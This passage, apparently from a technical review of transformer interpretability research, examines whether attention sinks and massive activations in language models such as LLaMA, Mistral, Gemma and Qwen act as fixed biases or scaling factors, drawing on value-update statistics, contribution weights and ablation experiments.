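The plots could look as they do even if the weights within each head vary. With a single massive token, only the length of a head's value update $p\,v_s$ varies within a prompt. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* a version of this for sinks in general. When one sink dominates, the outputs at all positions form a matrix of approximately rank one, so each row is approximately a multiple of the same vector, but the multiples can differ between rows.

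How visible the difference is depends on the size of p. The next table compares pairs of positions in the same head.

| Weights at two positions | Ratio of value updates | Ratio of 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.95 | 4.75 | 16 |
| 0.70 and 0.86 | 1.23 | 2.1 |
| 0.90 and 0.99 | 1.10 | 10 |

In the last row, the value update grows by 10 percent, which is hard to see in a plot, while the factor that multiplies the ordinary tokens' contribution shrinks tenfold. Only an exactly constant update would rule out the scaling account for a head, because a nearly constant update is compatible with strong scaling when the massive token receives most of the attention, which is common.

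Summing the heads' updates can hide more of the variation between positions. Suppose each of the 32 heads in a layer has a weight that is uniformly distributed between 0.20 and 0.95 across positions. The mean weight is 0.575 and the standard deviation is 0.217, so each head's value update has a relative spread of 38 percent. The spread of the whole layer's update depends on how the heads relate to each other. The table gives this spread relative to the length of the mean update, and the approximate cosine similarity between the updates at two positions. In the first three cases, all the value vectors have the same length.

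| Heads | Spread of the layer's update | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Vary independently, unrelated directions | 38% | 0.88 |
| Vary independently, same direction | 7% | 1.00 |
| Vary together | 38% | 1.00 |
| Four strong steady heads, 28 weak varying heads | 12% | 0.99 |

If the heads write in the same direction, their independent variations largely average out. If their directions are unrelated, the variations don't average out in this way, but the cosine similarity is still fairly high because the mean is large compared with the deviations. If the heads' contributions all scale together, only the length of the total update changes.

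In the fourth case, four of the 32 heads have value vectors five times as long as the rest and steady weights of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The layer's update looks almost constant, even though the weights in the other 28 heads vary over the full range.

For their 2024 plots, Mingjie Sun and colleagues split the attention output before the output projection, where each head has its own 128 entries. Heads cannot average out there unless the plots average over heads, as the plots of attention scores do. The fourth case is a more plausible explanation, because a few heads with long value vectors would set the scale of the plot and make variation in the others hard to see. The weights may instead have varied little in these short prompts.

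The sum of several heads' value updates can also vary more across positions than the individual updates do. Suppose two heads' value vectors have equal length and point in opposite directions after the projection. Their attention weights are 0.60 and 0.50 at one position, and 0.50 and 0.60 at another. Each head's update changes by a fifth or less between the two positions, but their sum reverses direction, with a magnitude of 0.1 times the vectors' length at both.

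### What a measurement would have to report

Three statistics would settle most of this. Write u for the value update of one head at one position in one prompt, and ū for its mean over all positions and prompts. Then one can compute

$$\text{direction: } \cos(u, \bar u), \qquad \text{length: } \frac{\text{SD}(\lVert u\rVert)}{\text{mean}(\lVert u\rVert)}, \qquad \text{share explained: } \frac{\lVert \bar u\rVert^2}{\text{mean}(\lVert u\rVert^2)}$$

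The last of these is the share of the updates' total squared length that remains when their mean replaces each update. It is 1 only if all updates are identical, and variation in their length or direction lowers it.

No single measure is sufficient. With one massive token, value updates at different positions in the same prompt always have a cosine similarity of 1, so only their lengths can differ. For two positions with attention weights of 0.20 and 0.95, the relative spread of length is 65 percent, yet the mean update still explains 70 percent of the mean squared length. For weights of 0.90 and 0.99, the figures are 5 percent and 99.8 percent. The value vector can change between prompts that begin with different words, so cosine similarity is informative when comparing them.

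A study should report these figures for each head and again for the sum after the output projection. The per-head figures show whether the weights respond to context, and the projected sum shows what the layer adds to the hidden state. Averages over heads are a poor substitute because heads can behave very differently. In the vision model DINOv2-L, Fesser and colleagues found some heads that show sink behavior for nearly 80 percent of images and others that never do.

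Comparisons between layers make sense only after the projection, because the entries of a head in layer 3 and those of a head in layer 15 start in different coordinate systems. The projection maps both to the same 4,096 channels, where one could compare the layers' updates directly.

Results for BOS tokens and delimiters should be reported separately, because the BOS token's value vector cannot vary between prompts and would inflate any average similarity that included it. Delimiters and first words can also differ greatly in scale, which is why Owen and colleagues computed separate mean activations for starting and non-starting tokens.

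Finally, the figures need a baseline from ordinary tokens. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, note that the hidden states of language models have a clear directional bias, so two unrelated tokens may have a cosine similarity well above zero. A similarity of 0.6 between massive-token updates would mean little if updates from random sets of tokens reached 0.5.

### Numerical tests in newer models

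As of October 2026, no one appears to have numerically replicated the 2024 observation, in LLaMA2-7B or in any newer model. Later papers mostly restate it without adding evidence. The survey by Su and colleagues describes value updates as nearly identical across all querying positions and inputs, but cites only the 2024 paper and its figure. Owen and colleagues repeat the decomposition without measuring it again. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), on multimodal models, uses the observation as the starting point for a different analysis.

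In the closest test, Ruscio and colleagues ran three models on 64 Wikipedia passages and recorded what each head adds to the hidden state at position 64, after the output projection. They then computed how similar the direction of each head's output is across passages. They ranked the heads by their attention to the first token and compared the top and bottom tenths.

| Model | BOS token | Top tenth | Bottom tenth |
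|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Yes | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Yes | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | No | 0.40 | 0.49 |

In Llama and Mistral, heads that attend strongly to the first token have more stable outputs, as the fixed-bias account predicts, but those outputs are far from constant. If the figures are averages over pairs of passages and the varying parts of the outputs are unrelated, then 0.66 corresponds to a constant part about 1.4 times as long as the varying part, and in Mistral the two parts are about equally long.

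These numbers describe a head's whole output, not the value update from the massive token. With a fixed BOS token, the direction of that token's update cannot vary, so the instability must come mainly from the ordinary tokens. The test does show that a head's output can change considerably from text to text even when the head gives much of its attention to a token with a fixed value vector.

Qwen is an exception, with a rank correlation of only 0.06 between attention to the first token and stability. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this to the missing BOS token, since the first token is a different word in each passage. That explains the low figure for the top tenth but not the high one for the bottom tenth. The explicit bias in the value projection of Qwen2.5 models may also contribute. Because attention weights sum to 1, every head passes this bias on in full, whichever tokens it attends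 to.

A second experiment on Qwen-2.5-3B shows more directly whether value updates stay the same across prompts. Ruscio and colleagues used 300 prompts that differed only in their first token and examined heads that attend strongly to that token. In two layer 5 heads that give it more than 99 percent of their attention, the token's identity explained 91 and 86 percent of the variance along the output's main direction of variation. Because the attention weight is so close to 1, each head's output is nearly equal to the token's value update, so the update does change with the first token.

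However, the high percentages are limited evidence, because the first token was the only difference between the prompts and so had to cause any variation in the output. The fixed-bias account depends on the size of that variation relative to the mean update, which explained variance does not measure. Layer 5 may also lie near the start of the plateau, since the step-up blocks in the larger Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 4 and 5. Regressions on deeper heads were too unstable to use.

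*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compares value vectors directly, though in models that process images along with text. In the model families that use full attention throughout, the value vectors of image tokens that act as sinks have a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.8 with that of the text sink, against a median of −0.1 for image tokens in general. If two equally long vectors have a similarity of 0.75, moving half of the attention from one to the other produces a change 35 percent as long as the original value update. If massive tokens in text models differed this much, a prompt with several of them would not receive a constant update even if their total attention weight were constant.

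Most of the remaining evidence concerns hidden states before the value matrix is applied. Peng and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token on 1,024 samples of web text and compared the first token's hidden state in each sample with the mean over all samples. After two layers, the cosine similarity was close to 1. They left out the condition with a BOS token because it would have been uninformative. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found that later sink tokens in a Llama-based speech model point in nearly the same direction as the BOS token. Both results extend the collapse seen in LLaMA2-7B to other models.

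*OrthoRank* (2025) reports that the first token's hidden state stays similar even between distant layers in five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, while the hidden states of tokens at positions 50 and 100 are similar only between nearby layers. These hidden states are the input to attention, and nobody seems to have compared the value updates themselves between layers.

### With and without a BOS token

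Without a BOS token, whether the first token supplies an update depends on the model. Peng and colleagues measured the share of heads in which attention to the first token exceeds 0.3. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share from the third layer onward is 95.4 percent with or without a BOS token. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, it drops from 87.9 to 1.9 percent when they remove the BOS token. They attribute the drop to sliding-window attention, in which later tokens lose access to the start of the text, so the model never learns to use the first position itself.

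Ruscio and colleagues' result for Llama-3.2-1B seems to contradict that of Peng and colleagues, but the two groups may have measured different layers. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the BOS token with a random uncommon token, attention to the first position fell below 0.05. Peng and colleagues used ordinary text without a BOS token and found a sink at that position in 90.9 percent of the model's heads from the third layer onward. Their percentages for different starting layers imply that without a BOS token, no head in the first two layers exceeds the sink threshold, so the results agree if Ruscio and colleagues measured attention in one of those layers. The choice of tokens may also explain part of the difference.

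Gemma models depend much more on the BOS token. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B without it. In Gemma-3 models, massive activations persist without the token but are much smaller. Removing it also changes perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Perplexity with BOS | Perplexity without BOS | Massive activations without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 5.12 | Yes |
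| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 7.28 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 5.00 | Yes |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 311 million | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 57.14 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 122.60 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 8.47 | Yes, smaller |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 14.35 | Yes, smaller |

Removing the BOS token from Gemma's input takes away a constant value update, but it also gives the model a kind of input that may have been rare or absent in its training data. The comparison therefore cannot show that Gemma fails because it loses the update.

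Mistral is more puzzling because, without a BOS token, it keeps its massive activations and its perplexity even though its first token receives little attention. Delimiters may take over the first token's role, which would fit the finding by Mingjie Sun and colleagues that Mistral-7B develops massive activations at delimiters and some common words. If so, the value update would come from tokens whose number and position vary from text to text.

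### Other differences between model families

Owen and colleagues also found that not all models have the flat plateau seen in LLaMA2-7B. In Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma-3 models, the largest activations grow from layer to layer, possibly because these models normalize both before and after each block. Falcon-2-11B has several stepwise increases in its middle layers, and Gemma-7B has a spike in the last layer. Normalization removes such growth if the spike channels keep their proportions, but a change in those proportions would alter the value vector.

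The tokens that have massive activations also vary. In Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, Owen and colleagues found them at words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold", which are neither delimiters nor words with little meaning. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found them in LLaMA2-70B at the digits "0" and "2", but only in some contexts, such as dates. Fine-tuning can also change which tokens have them. Massive activations disappeared from line breaks in Mixtral-8x7B after Mistral AI trained it to follow instructions, but they stayed in the same places in the LLaMA2 models after fine-tuning.

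These differences matter most to the fixed-bias account where they affect S. LLaMA2-7B is close to the best case for a constant value update because it has at most two massive tokens per text, and their normalized hidden states are nearly identical. Gemma-4, a later Google model, is at the other extreme. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, its sliding-window layers cannot attend to the text sink, and the image tokens that attract attention in those layers have value vectors of ordinary size.

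## The size and direction of the contribution

The size of a value update depends on both the attention weight and the length of the value vector. If a massive token receives 70 percent of a head's attention but its value vector is one-twentieth as long as an ordinary token's, its contribution is only 0.035 times the length of an ordinary value vector. An ordinary token with 4 percent of the attention contributes more. The plots from LLaMA2-7B show how similar the value updates are to each other, but their effect also depends on their length and on whether they point with or against the rest of the attention output.

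### Sink tokens have short value vectors

Many researchers have read attention weights as a measure of how much each token influences the output. In *Attention is not only a weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues took the length of the value vectors into account as well. As Cunningham and Muça Cirone describe it, this norm-based analysis multiplies the two:

$$p_{k,i}\,\lVert \tilde v_i \rVert$$

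Here $\tilde v_i$ is the value vector after the output projection. Cunningham and Muça Cirone cite the 2020 paper among those that found short value vectors at sink tokens.

The same pattern appears in the Llama models. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the first token of LLaMA3-8B has a much longer hidden-state vector than the other tokens do on average, but much shorter key and value vectors. An and colleagues found short value vectors at the outlier tokens of LLaMA2-7B in most heads and layers. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call the phenomenon a "value-state drain" in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*. They measured it in Llama-3.1-8B after the output projection, using the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." with a BOS token in front.

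All three papers show the lengths only in plots. For Llama-3.1-8B, averages that Cunningham and Muça Cirone publish allow a rough estimate. The first token's share of 0.708 falls to 0.159 once they multiply each attention weight by the length of the projected value vector. Suppose these shares add up to 1 within a head and the averages describe a typical head. If the first token's value vector is r times as long as an ordinary one, then

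$$\frac{0.708\,r}{0.708\,r + 0.292} = 0.159, \qquad r \approx 0.08$$

The same calculation gives 0.10 for the 1B model. These are only estimates of scale, because an average over heads may not describe any single head. The published figures for the 3B and 8B models are identical on all three measures, probably because of a copying error in one row.

Chen and colleagues' decomposition of the value matrix explains the short vectors in LLaMA2-7B, but not why training produces such a matrix.

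### Dormant heads

A head that gives nearly all its attention to a token with a short value vector adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Guo and colleagues call such a head dormant, and call it active when it attends to relevant tokens and contributes substantially. Whether a head is dormant can depend on the text. Their main example is head 25 in layer 16 of LLaMA2-7B (counting from 0), which attends mostly to the sink on Wikipedia text but not on code from GitHub. When they set the head's output to zero, the model's loss rose sharply on code but hardly changed on Wikipedia text.

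Zeroing a head removes its entire output, including the sink's value update. On Wikipedia text, the model evidently doesn't need this head's constant contribution. This is evidence that the contribution isn't an important bias, but only for one head out of 1,024, which Guo and colleagues chose because the condition that activates it is easy to interpret. Small constants from many heads could still matter together.

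To explain how dormant heads arise, researchers trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on an artificial task. Each sequence starts with a BOS token. After most tokens, the next token is drawn with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current token. Three tokens are "triggers", and the token after a trigger is a copy of the one before it. The trained feed-forward block handles the fixed probabilities, and the head handles the copying. At ordinary tokens, where there is nothing to copy, the head attends to the BOS token, which has the shortest value vector in the prompt.

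In a simplified version of this model, the head's output at an ordinary token is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + \sum_j M_j\,\xi_j\,e_j}{e^{\alpha} + M}$$

where α is the attention score of the BOS token, β is its value vector, and all other scores are 0. $M_j$ is the number of times that token j has occurred, M is the total number of tokens after the BOS token, and $\xi_j e_j$ is the value vector of token j. The feed-forward block already predicts the next token correctly, so whatever the head adds can only do harm. If β is small and uniform, training raises α, which shrinks the contribution of the other tokens. If α is large, training pushes β toward a uniform vector, which is harmless because adding the same number to every token's output score does not change the predicted probabilities. From a random start, this reduces the length of β by a factor of about the square root of the vocabulary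 size, or 8 for the 64 tokens in the task. Guo and colleagues call this process "mutual reinforcement".

They found a similar sequence in OLMo-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. In layer 24, average attention to the first token and the full stop rose quickly to between 0.9 and 1. These tokens' value vectors then shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while their attention scores grew relative to those of other tokens. The timing fits the theory, but the measurements come from one layer and one short prompt.

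The theory also predicts that ordinary tokens eventually give the sink almost identical attention scores. To test this in the finished OLMo model, Guo and colleagues appended 128 random tokens to the prompt, one at a time, and compared their attention scores in layer 24. The scores for the two sink tokens varied much less than those for other tokens. The sink's score is therefore nearly constant, but its attention weight may still vary because it also depends on the scores for other tokens.

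### How a short value update can still matter

Dormant heads seem hard to reconcile with the idea that the model needs the sink's contribution as a bias. An and colleagues list "fixed but important biases" as one hypothesis about outlier tokens, but cite the tokens' short value vectors in support of a rival hypothesis, that the tokens act as scaling factors. Yet a short value vector can still make up most of what a head adds, because a large attention weight on the sink leaves little weight for the other tokens.

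The next table gives lengths relative to an ordinary value vector and uses the estimate of 0.08 for the sink's. The length of the ordinary tokens' contribution depends on how they share the remaining attention. If it is spread evenly over many tokens, their value vectors partly cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report an average cosine similarity of 0.2 between these vectors, which would make their mean about 45 percent as long as a single one.

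| Weight on the sink | Sink's value update | Ordinary contribution, one token | Ordinary contribution, many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.024 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.056 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.076 | 0.05 | 0.022 |
| 0.99 | 0.079 | 0.01 | 0.004 |

At a weight of 0.95, the sink's value update is already longer than everything else the head adds. A dormant head therefore still adds a short vector that is almost the same at every position. Suppose 24 of the 32 heads in a layer are dormant at this weight, each adding a vector about 0.076 times as long as an ordinary value vector. If these vectors point in unrelated directions, their sum is about √24 × 0.076 ≈ 0.37 times as long as an ordinary value vector, which is more than many active heads add.

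So it can be true both that the head does almost nothing and that the layer adds a bias. Comparing lengths cannot show whether later layers need that bias.

### Contribution weights

Norm-based analysis treats two vectors of equal length as equally important even if one cancels the other. To include direction, Cunningham and Muça Cirone project each weighted value vector onto the attention output and divide by the output's squared length. The contribution weight of token i at position k is

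$$c_{k,i} = \frac{\langle o_k,\; p_{k,i}\tilde v_i\rangle}{\lVert o_k\rVert^2} = p_{k,i}\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde v_i\rVert}{\lVert o_k\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_k,\tilde v_i)$$

Here $o_k$ is the output after the projection, either of one head or of the whole layer. The right-hand side splits the contribution into the attention weight, the relative norm of the value vector and its cosine with the output. Contribution weights add up to 1, over all tokens for a single head and over all tokens and heads for a layer. Unlike attention weights, they can be negative, which happens when the value vector has a negative cosine with the output.

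For example, suppose a massive token has the value vector (−1, 1) and the weighted average of the ordinary tokens is (10, 0).

| Weight on the massive token | Its value update | Ordinary contribution | Output | Its contribution weight | Ordinary tokens' contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | (−0.80, 0.80) | (2.0, 0) | (1.20, 0.80) | −0.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.95 | (−0.95, 0.95) | (0.5, 0) | (−0.45, 0.95) | 1.20 | −0.20 |

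In the upper row, the massive token's three factors are 0.80, 0.98 and −0.196, and their product is −0.15. The token receives 80 percent of the attention but contributes slightly against the output. When its attention weight is 0.95, the same value vector dominates the output, and the ordinary tokens have negative contributions. The sign of a token's contribution weight therefore depends on its relation to the current output, and it can change while every value vector stays the same.

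In Llama-3.1-8B on educational web text, Cunningham and Muça Cirone fitted contribution weights with each factor and with products of the factors. For the first token, the attention weight alone explains 8 percent of the variance, and the product of relative norm and cosine explains 73 percent. For later tokens, the attention weight alone explains 45 percent, and its product with the cosine explains 83 percent. From these fits, they conclude that the first token's contribution is independent of its attention weight. However, the relative norm and the cosine both depend on the output, which depends on the attention weight. In the example, changing only that weight moved the contribution from −0.15 to 1.20. The dependence is weaker but still present when $o_k$ is the sum of 32 heads.

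The first token's contribution weight averages 0.142 in Llama-3.1-8B, a fifth of its attention weight. In the 1B model it averages 0.243, which is higher than the token's share of value-weighted attention (0.147), although the paper's text says that including direction lowers the share further. Both averages are positive, so the first token adds more to the length of the attention output than it takes away. About a seventh of the output in the 8B model comes from this single, mostly uninformative token, and a bias could easily be that large.

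### Removing tokens by contribution

To test whether contribution weights identify the tokens that matter, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens in every head by their average contribution to later positions. They set the projected value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero, layer by layer, and measured the change in perplexity. They compared contribution weights (in absolute value) with attention weights, norm-based weights, and norm-based weights divided by the length of the layer's output.

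The tests used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on texts of up to 512 tokens, taken from GSM8K math problems and FineWeb-Edu web pages. With few exceptions, removing the tokens ranked highest by contribution weights did the most damage, and removing the tokens ranked lowest by them did the least. Attention weights performed worst. Llama-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on several question-answering and language tasks at higher removal rates when contribution weights determined which tokens to remove. Adding direction improved the ranking more than adding length did.

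Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded sink tokens from their main test, identifying them by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the BOS token. They reasoned that deleting tokens without meaning would distort a comparison of semantic importance. The exclusion is sensible for their purpose, but it means the main results support the method only for ordinary tokens.

An appendix reports that when sinks could also be removed, removing the tokens ranked highest by attention weight made the models collapse at once. Removing those ranked highest by contribution weight degraded the models more gradually, because this measure ranked the sinks lower. In Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, most measures classed some of them as unimportant, and removing the tokens classed as unimportant soon hurt the model. A model can therefore depend on a sink whose measured contribution is small.

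These removals set value vectors to zero but leave the attention weights alone, so the factor 1 − p does not change within the same layer. The collapse could therefore come from losing the bias that the value update provides. It could also come from losing the sink, because the removals affect the layers before the massive activations appear. Without its own value vector in those layers, the first token might never become massive.

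### Opposing directions

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's projected value vector has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, which have a similarity of about +0.2 with each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone call the first token anti-aligned. They credit *OrthoRank* and Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) with finding a similar opposition between hidden states. Cancedda mainly analyzes how sinks attract attention, and he found that they need signals at the tail end of the hidden state's spectrum to do so.

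Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the opposition serves to cancel a drift caused by irrelevant tokens. A head gives many of these tokens small weights, and their contributions add up because their value vectors share a common direction. The sink's value vector has a negative component along that direction. On this view, sinks actively suppress information instead of passively absorbing attention.

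The reported angles limit how much the sink's value update can suppress the output by opposing the ordinary tokens' contribution. If that contribution has a fixed length and the update is at an angle θ of more than 90 degrees to it, their sum is at least sin θ times that length. For a cosine of −0.2, the update can shorten the output by at most 2 percent. If attention is spread evenly over many ordinary tokens, the cosine with their mean is about −0.45, and the limit is 11 percent. By comparison, an attention weight of 0.7 on the sink reduces the ordinary tokens' contribution by 70 percent through the softmax alone. The opposition may be stronger than average in individual heads, but in a typical head most of the suppression must come from the sink absorbing attention.

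Cancelling the drift along one direction is easier. With a sink value vector of length 0.08 and evenly spread attention, the sink cancels this drift completely at a weight of about 0.93. The head's output is then the component of the sink's value update perpendicular to the common direction. Its length is about 0.066, twice that of the ordinary contribution the sink has cancelled. At such weights, the sink mostly replaces a variable output with a nearly constant one rather than silencing the head, which is close to what the fixed-bias account describes.

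Cunningham and Muça Cirone also found that the output is shortest at an attention weight clearly below 1, and present this as evidence of active suppression. In the notation for a single sink, they approximate the output's length by

$$\lVert o_k\rVert \approx \sqrt{p^2\lVert v_s\rVert^2 + 2p(1-p)\gamma + (1-p)^2\kappa^2}$$

where κ is the length of $\bar v_k$ and γ is its dot product with $v_s$, with both vectors taken after the projection. The minimum lies at

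$$p_{\min} = \frac{\kappa^2-\gamma}{\kappa^2-2\gamma+\lVert v_s\rVert^2}$$

This result does not require opposition. If $\bar v_k$ is ten times as long as $v_s$ and at right angles to it, the minimum is at 0.990, and a cosine of −0.2 only moves it to 0.971. The minimum is below 1 because a sink with a non-zero value vector still contributes when it has all the attention. A minimum well below 1, however, suggests strong opposition or a relatively long sink vector in that head.

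The best argument that the opposition has a function may come from the artificial task. Cunningham and Muça Cirone consider the pattern unexplained by earlier theories, but the simplified model of Guo and colleagues predicts something very similar. Its loss is lowest when

$$\beta = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha}\,(M_1\xi_1, \ldots, M_V\xi_V)$$

for any constant c, where **1** is the vector with 1 in every entry and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If we insert this into the head's output, the ordinary tokens' contribution cancels exactly, leaving a uniform vector that has no effect on the prediction. Apart from that harmless part, the sink's value vector points directly against the sum of the others. It is also short when α is large, because little then remains to cancel.

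The derivation assumes that every token occurs equally often at all positions and in all sequences. In real text, the unwanted contribution varies, so a fixed value vector can cancel only its average. In language models, the sink should therefore add a constant correction to an average drift, which would make it both a bias and a suppressor.

### Setting the sink's value vector to zero

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether the sink's value vector matters in a trained model by gradually scaling it down to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. On 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each, perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. They plot the increase without stating its size, so it is unclear whether the effect is slight or severe.

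This test is cleaner than removing tokens from every layer, because it starts after the massive activations have formed. It also leaves the softmax denominator unchanged in the layer where it is applied. If the sink's only function were to reduce 1 − p, setting its value vector to zero should do little harm. The rise in perplexity is evidence that the trained model uses the value update, even though the update is small.

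If removing the update harms the model, that is only weak evidence that the model uses the update to oppose other tokens. Later layers learned to work with a nearly constant addition, and removing it could disturb them whatever its direction. A more specific test would remove only the update's component along the common direction of the ordinary tokens, and compare the damage with that from removing an orthogonal component of equal length. If the update's function is cancellation, removing the component along the common direction should do much more damage.

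Cunningham and Muça Cirone also define a cone around the mean value vector that contains 90 percent of the ordinary value vectors. Short head outputs lie outside this cone when the sink is intact, but they all lie inside it when the sink's value vector is set to zero. This is largely due to geometry, because without the sink, a head's output is a sum of ordinary value vectors with positive weights, and a sum of vectors from a cone narrower than a half-space stays inside the cone. The result would therefore look much the same whether or not the model benefited from having those outputs outside the cone.

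Experiments by Gu and colleagues suggest that models can learn to do without a sink that opposes other tokens. They trained Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters with an extra learned key in every head and fixed its value vector at zero, so that it added nothing to the head's output. This key became a sink in 73 percent of heads, and the first token was no longer a sink in any. Validation loss was 3.72, against 3.73 with ordinary attention and 3.72 when the extra value vector was learnable and so could oppose other tokens.

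When Gu and colleagues instead fixed the additional value vector at a length of 20 in a single channel, only 1.5 percent of heads used the key as a sink, and the first token became a sink again in 26 percent. Loss stayed at 3.71. They suggest that the rest of the model has difficulty compensating for a long fixed vector, so training moves the surplus attention to a token whose value vector it can still adjust.

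These models are more than a hundred times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, and a larger model might make better use of a sink that can oppose drift. The two experiments also test different things, because Gu and colleagues let every other weight adapt to a value vector of zero from the start of training, while Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed the value update from a model trained with it. A trained model may depend on a constant even if it could have learned to work without it.

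## Changing activations in trained models

A layer can add the same vector for every text even if that vector doesn't improve the model's predictions. Researchers test whether massive activations matter by changing them in a trained model and measuring how much worse it predicts text. Mingjie Sun and colleagues did this in 2024, and they described massive activations as indispensable bias terms largely because of the result.

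### Zero and mean replacement

They edited one hidden state per run, at the output of the layer where massive activations first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B). They either set the massive activations to zero or used mean replacement, which sets each one to its average over 100 sequences from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. All later layers then ran as usual. The table gives perplexity on three text collections and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

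| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

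Setting four activations to zero breaks LLaMA2-7B. Random guessing would score about 40 percent on the five tests, because three offer two answers and two offer four.

As a control, Mingjie Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations of about median magnitude. This did no harm, so the model does not break whenever four activations are zeroed. But a median activation is about 0.2, so zeroing one changes the hidden state over 10,000 times less than zeroing a spike of 2,500. A stricter control would change other channels by as much as removing the spike does.

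They ran a similar test on CLIP ViT-L, a model that matches images with text. Its massive activations first appear in layer 13, at image patches whose position varies from image to image. Zeroing the two largest significantly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, an image classification test, while setting them to their means made almost no difference.

Owen and colleagues repeated the language test on more models. These are some of their perplexities on WikiText, with the BOS token included:

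| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26.2 million | 4.99 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

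Replacing massive activations with their mean was harmless in almost every model. Setting them to zero ruined some models but barely affected others, changing perplexity by half a percent or less in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. Owen and colleagues conclude that massive activations are not always important. They found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would damage, although the damage tends to be greatest in models where massive activations rise suddenly and then stay flat.

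In Phi-2 and OPT, massive activations build up gradually over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they grow in several steps. An edit at the layer where they first appear comes before most of this growth, so later layers may rebuild them. If the edit does no harm, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't need them.

### Why the mean is harmless and zero is not

Mean replacement shows that the variation in a few activations doesn't matter. In LLaMA2-7B, normalization almost guarantees this result. A token's two spikes seem to vary together, and normalization removes any change they share. If so, replacing them with their means leaves their normalized values the same and changes only the other channels, which are tiny, by about 5.5 percent. Even if the two spikes varied independently, the normalized vector would typically shift by only about 3 percent of its length.

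The test leaves the other 4,094 channels of each massive token unchanged and doesn't replace the value updates. The attention weights can also still vary with context. The scaling account therefore predicts the same harmless outcome.

Zeroing, by contrast, changes too much to show what the model depends on. It removes the constant value vector, but it also changes the token's key, so the token may stop attracting attention and all other tokens may contribute more. It also changes the effect of normalization. In the earlier example, normalizing with the spikes present made the massive token's other channels about 230 times weaker than an ordinary token's. Without the spikes, these channels enter attention at full strength, so the token's value vector, which was short and nearly constant, becomes ordinary in length and specific to that token.

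The collapse could therefore come from a lost bias, lost scaling or an unwanted vector that was absent from training. Cunningham and Muça Cirone avoided the last problem by scaling down only the sink's value vector in Llama-3.1-8B, and perplexity still rose.

### Clamping whole channels

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator*, made a stronger intervention in three models. He clamped three spike channels between all layers, setting each either to zero or to its median in that layer. The channels were 138, 378 and 447 in GPT-2, 130, 357 and 966 in Pythia-410m, and 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama-3-8B. For comparison, he clamped three random channels. The inputs were eight sequences of 128 tokens, each preceded by a BOS token.

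| Model | Attention to BOS, before | Attention to BOS, clamped | Loss, before | Loss, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

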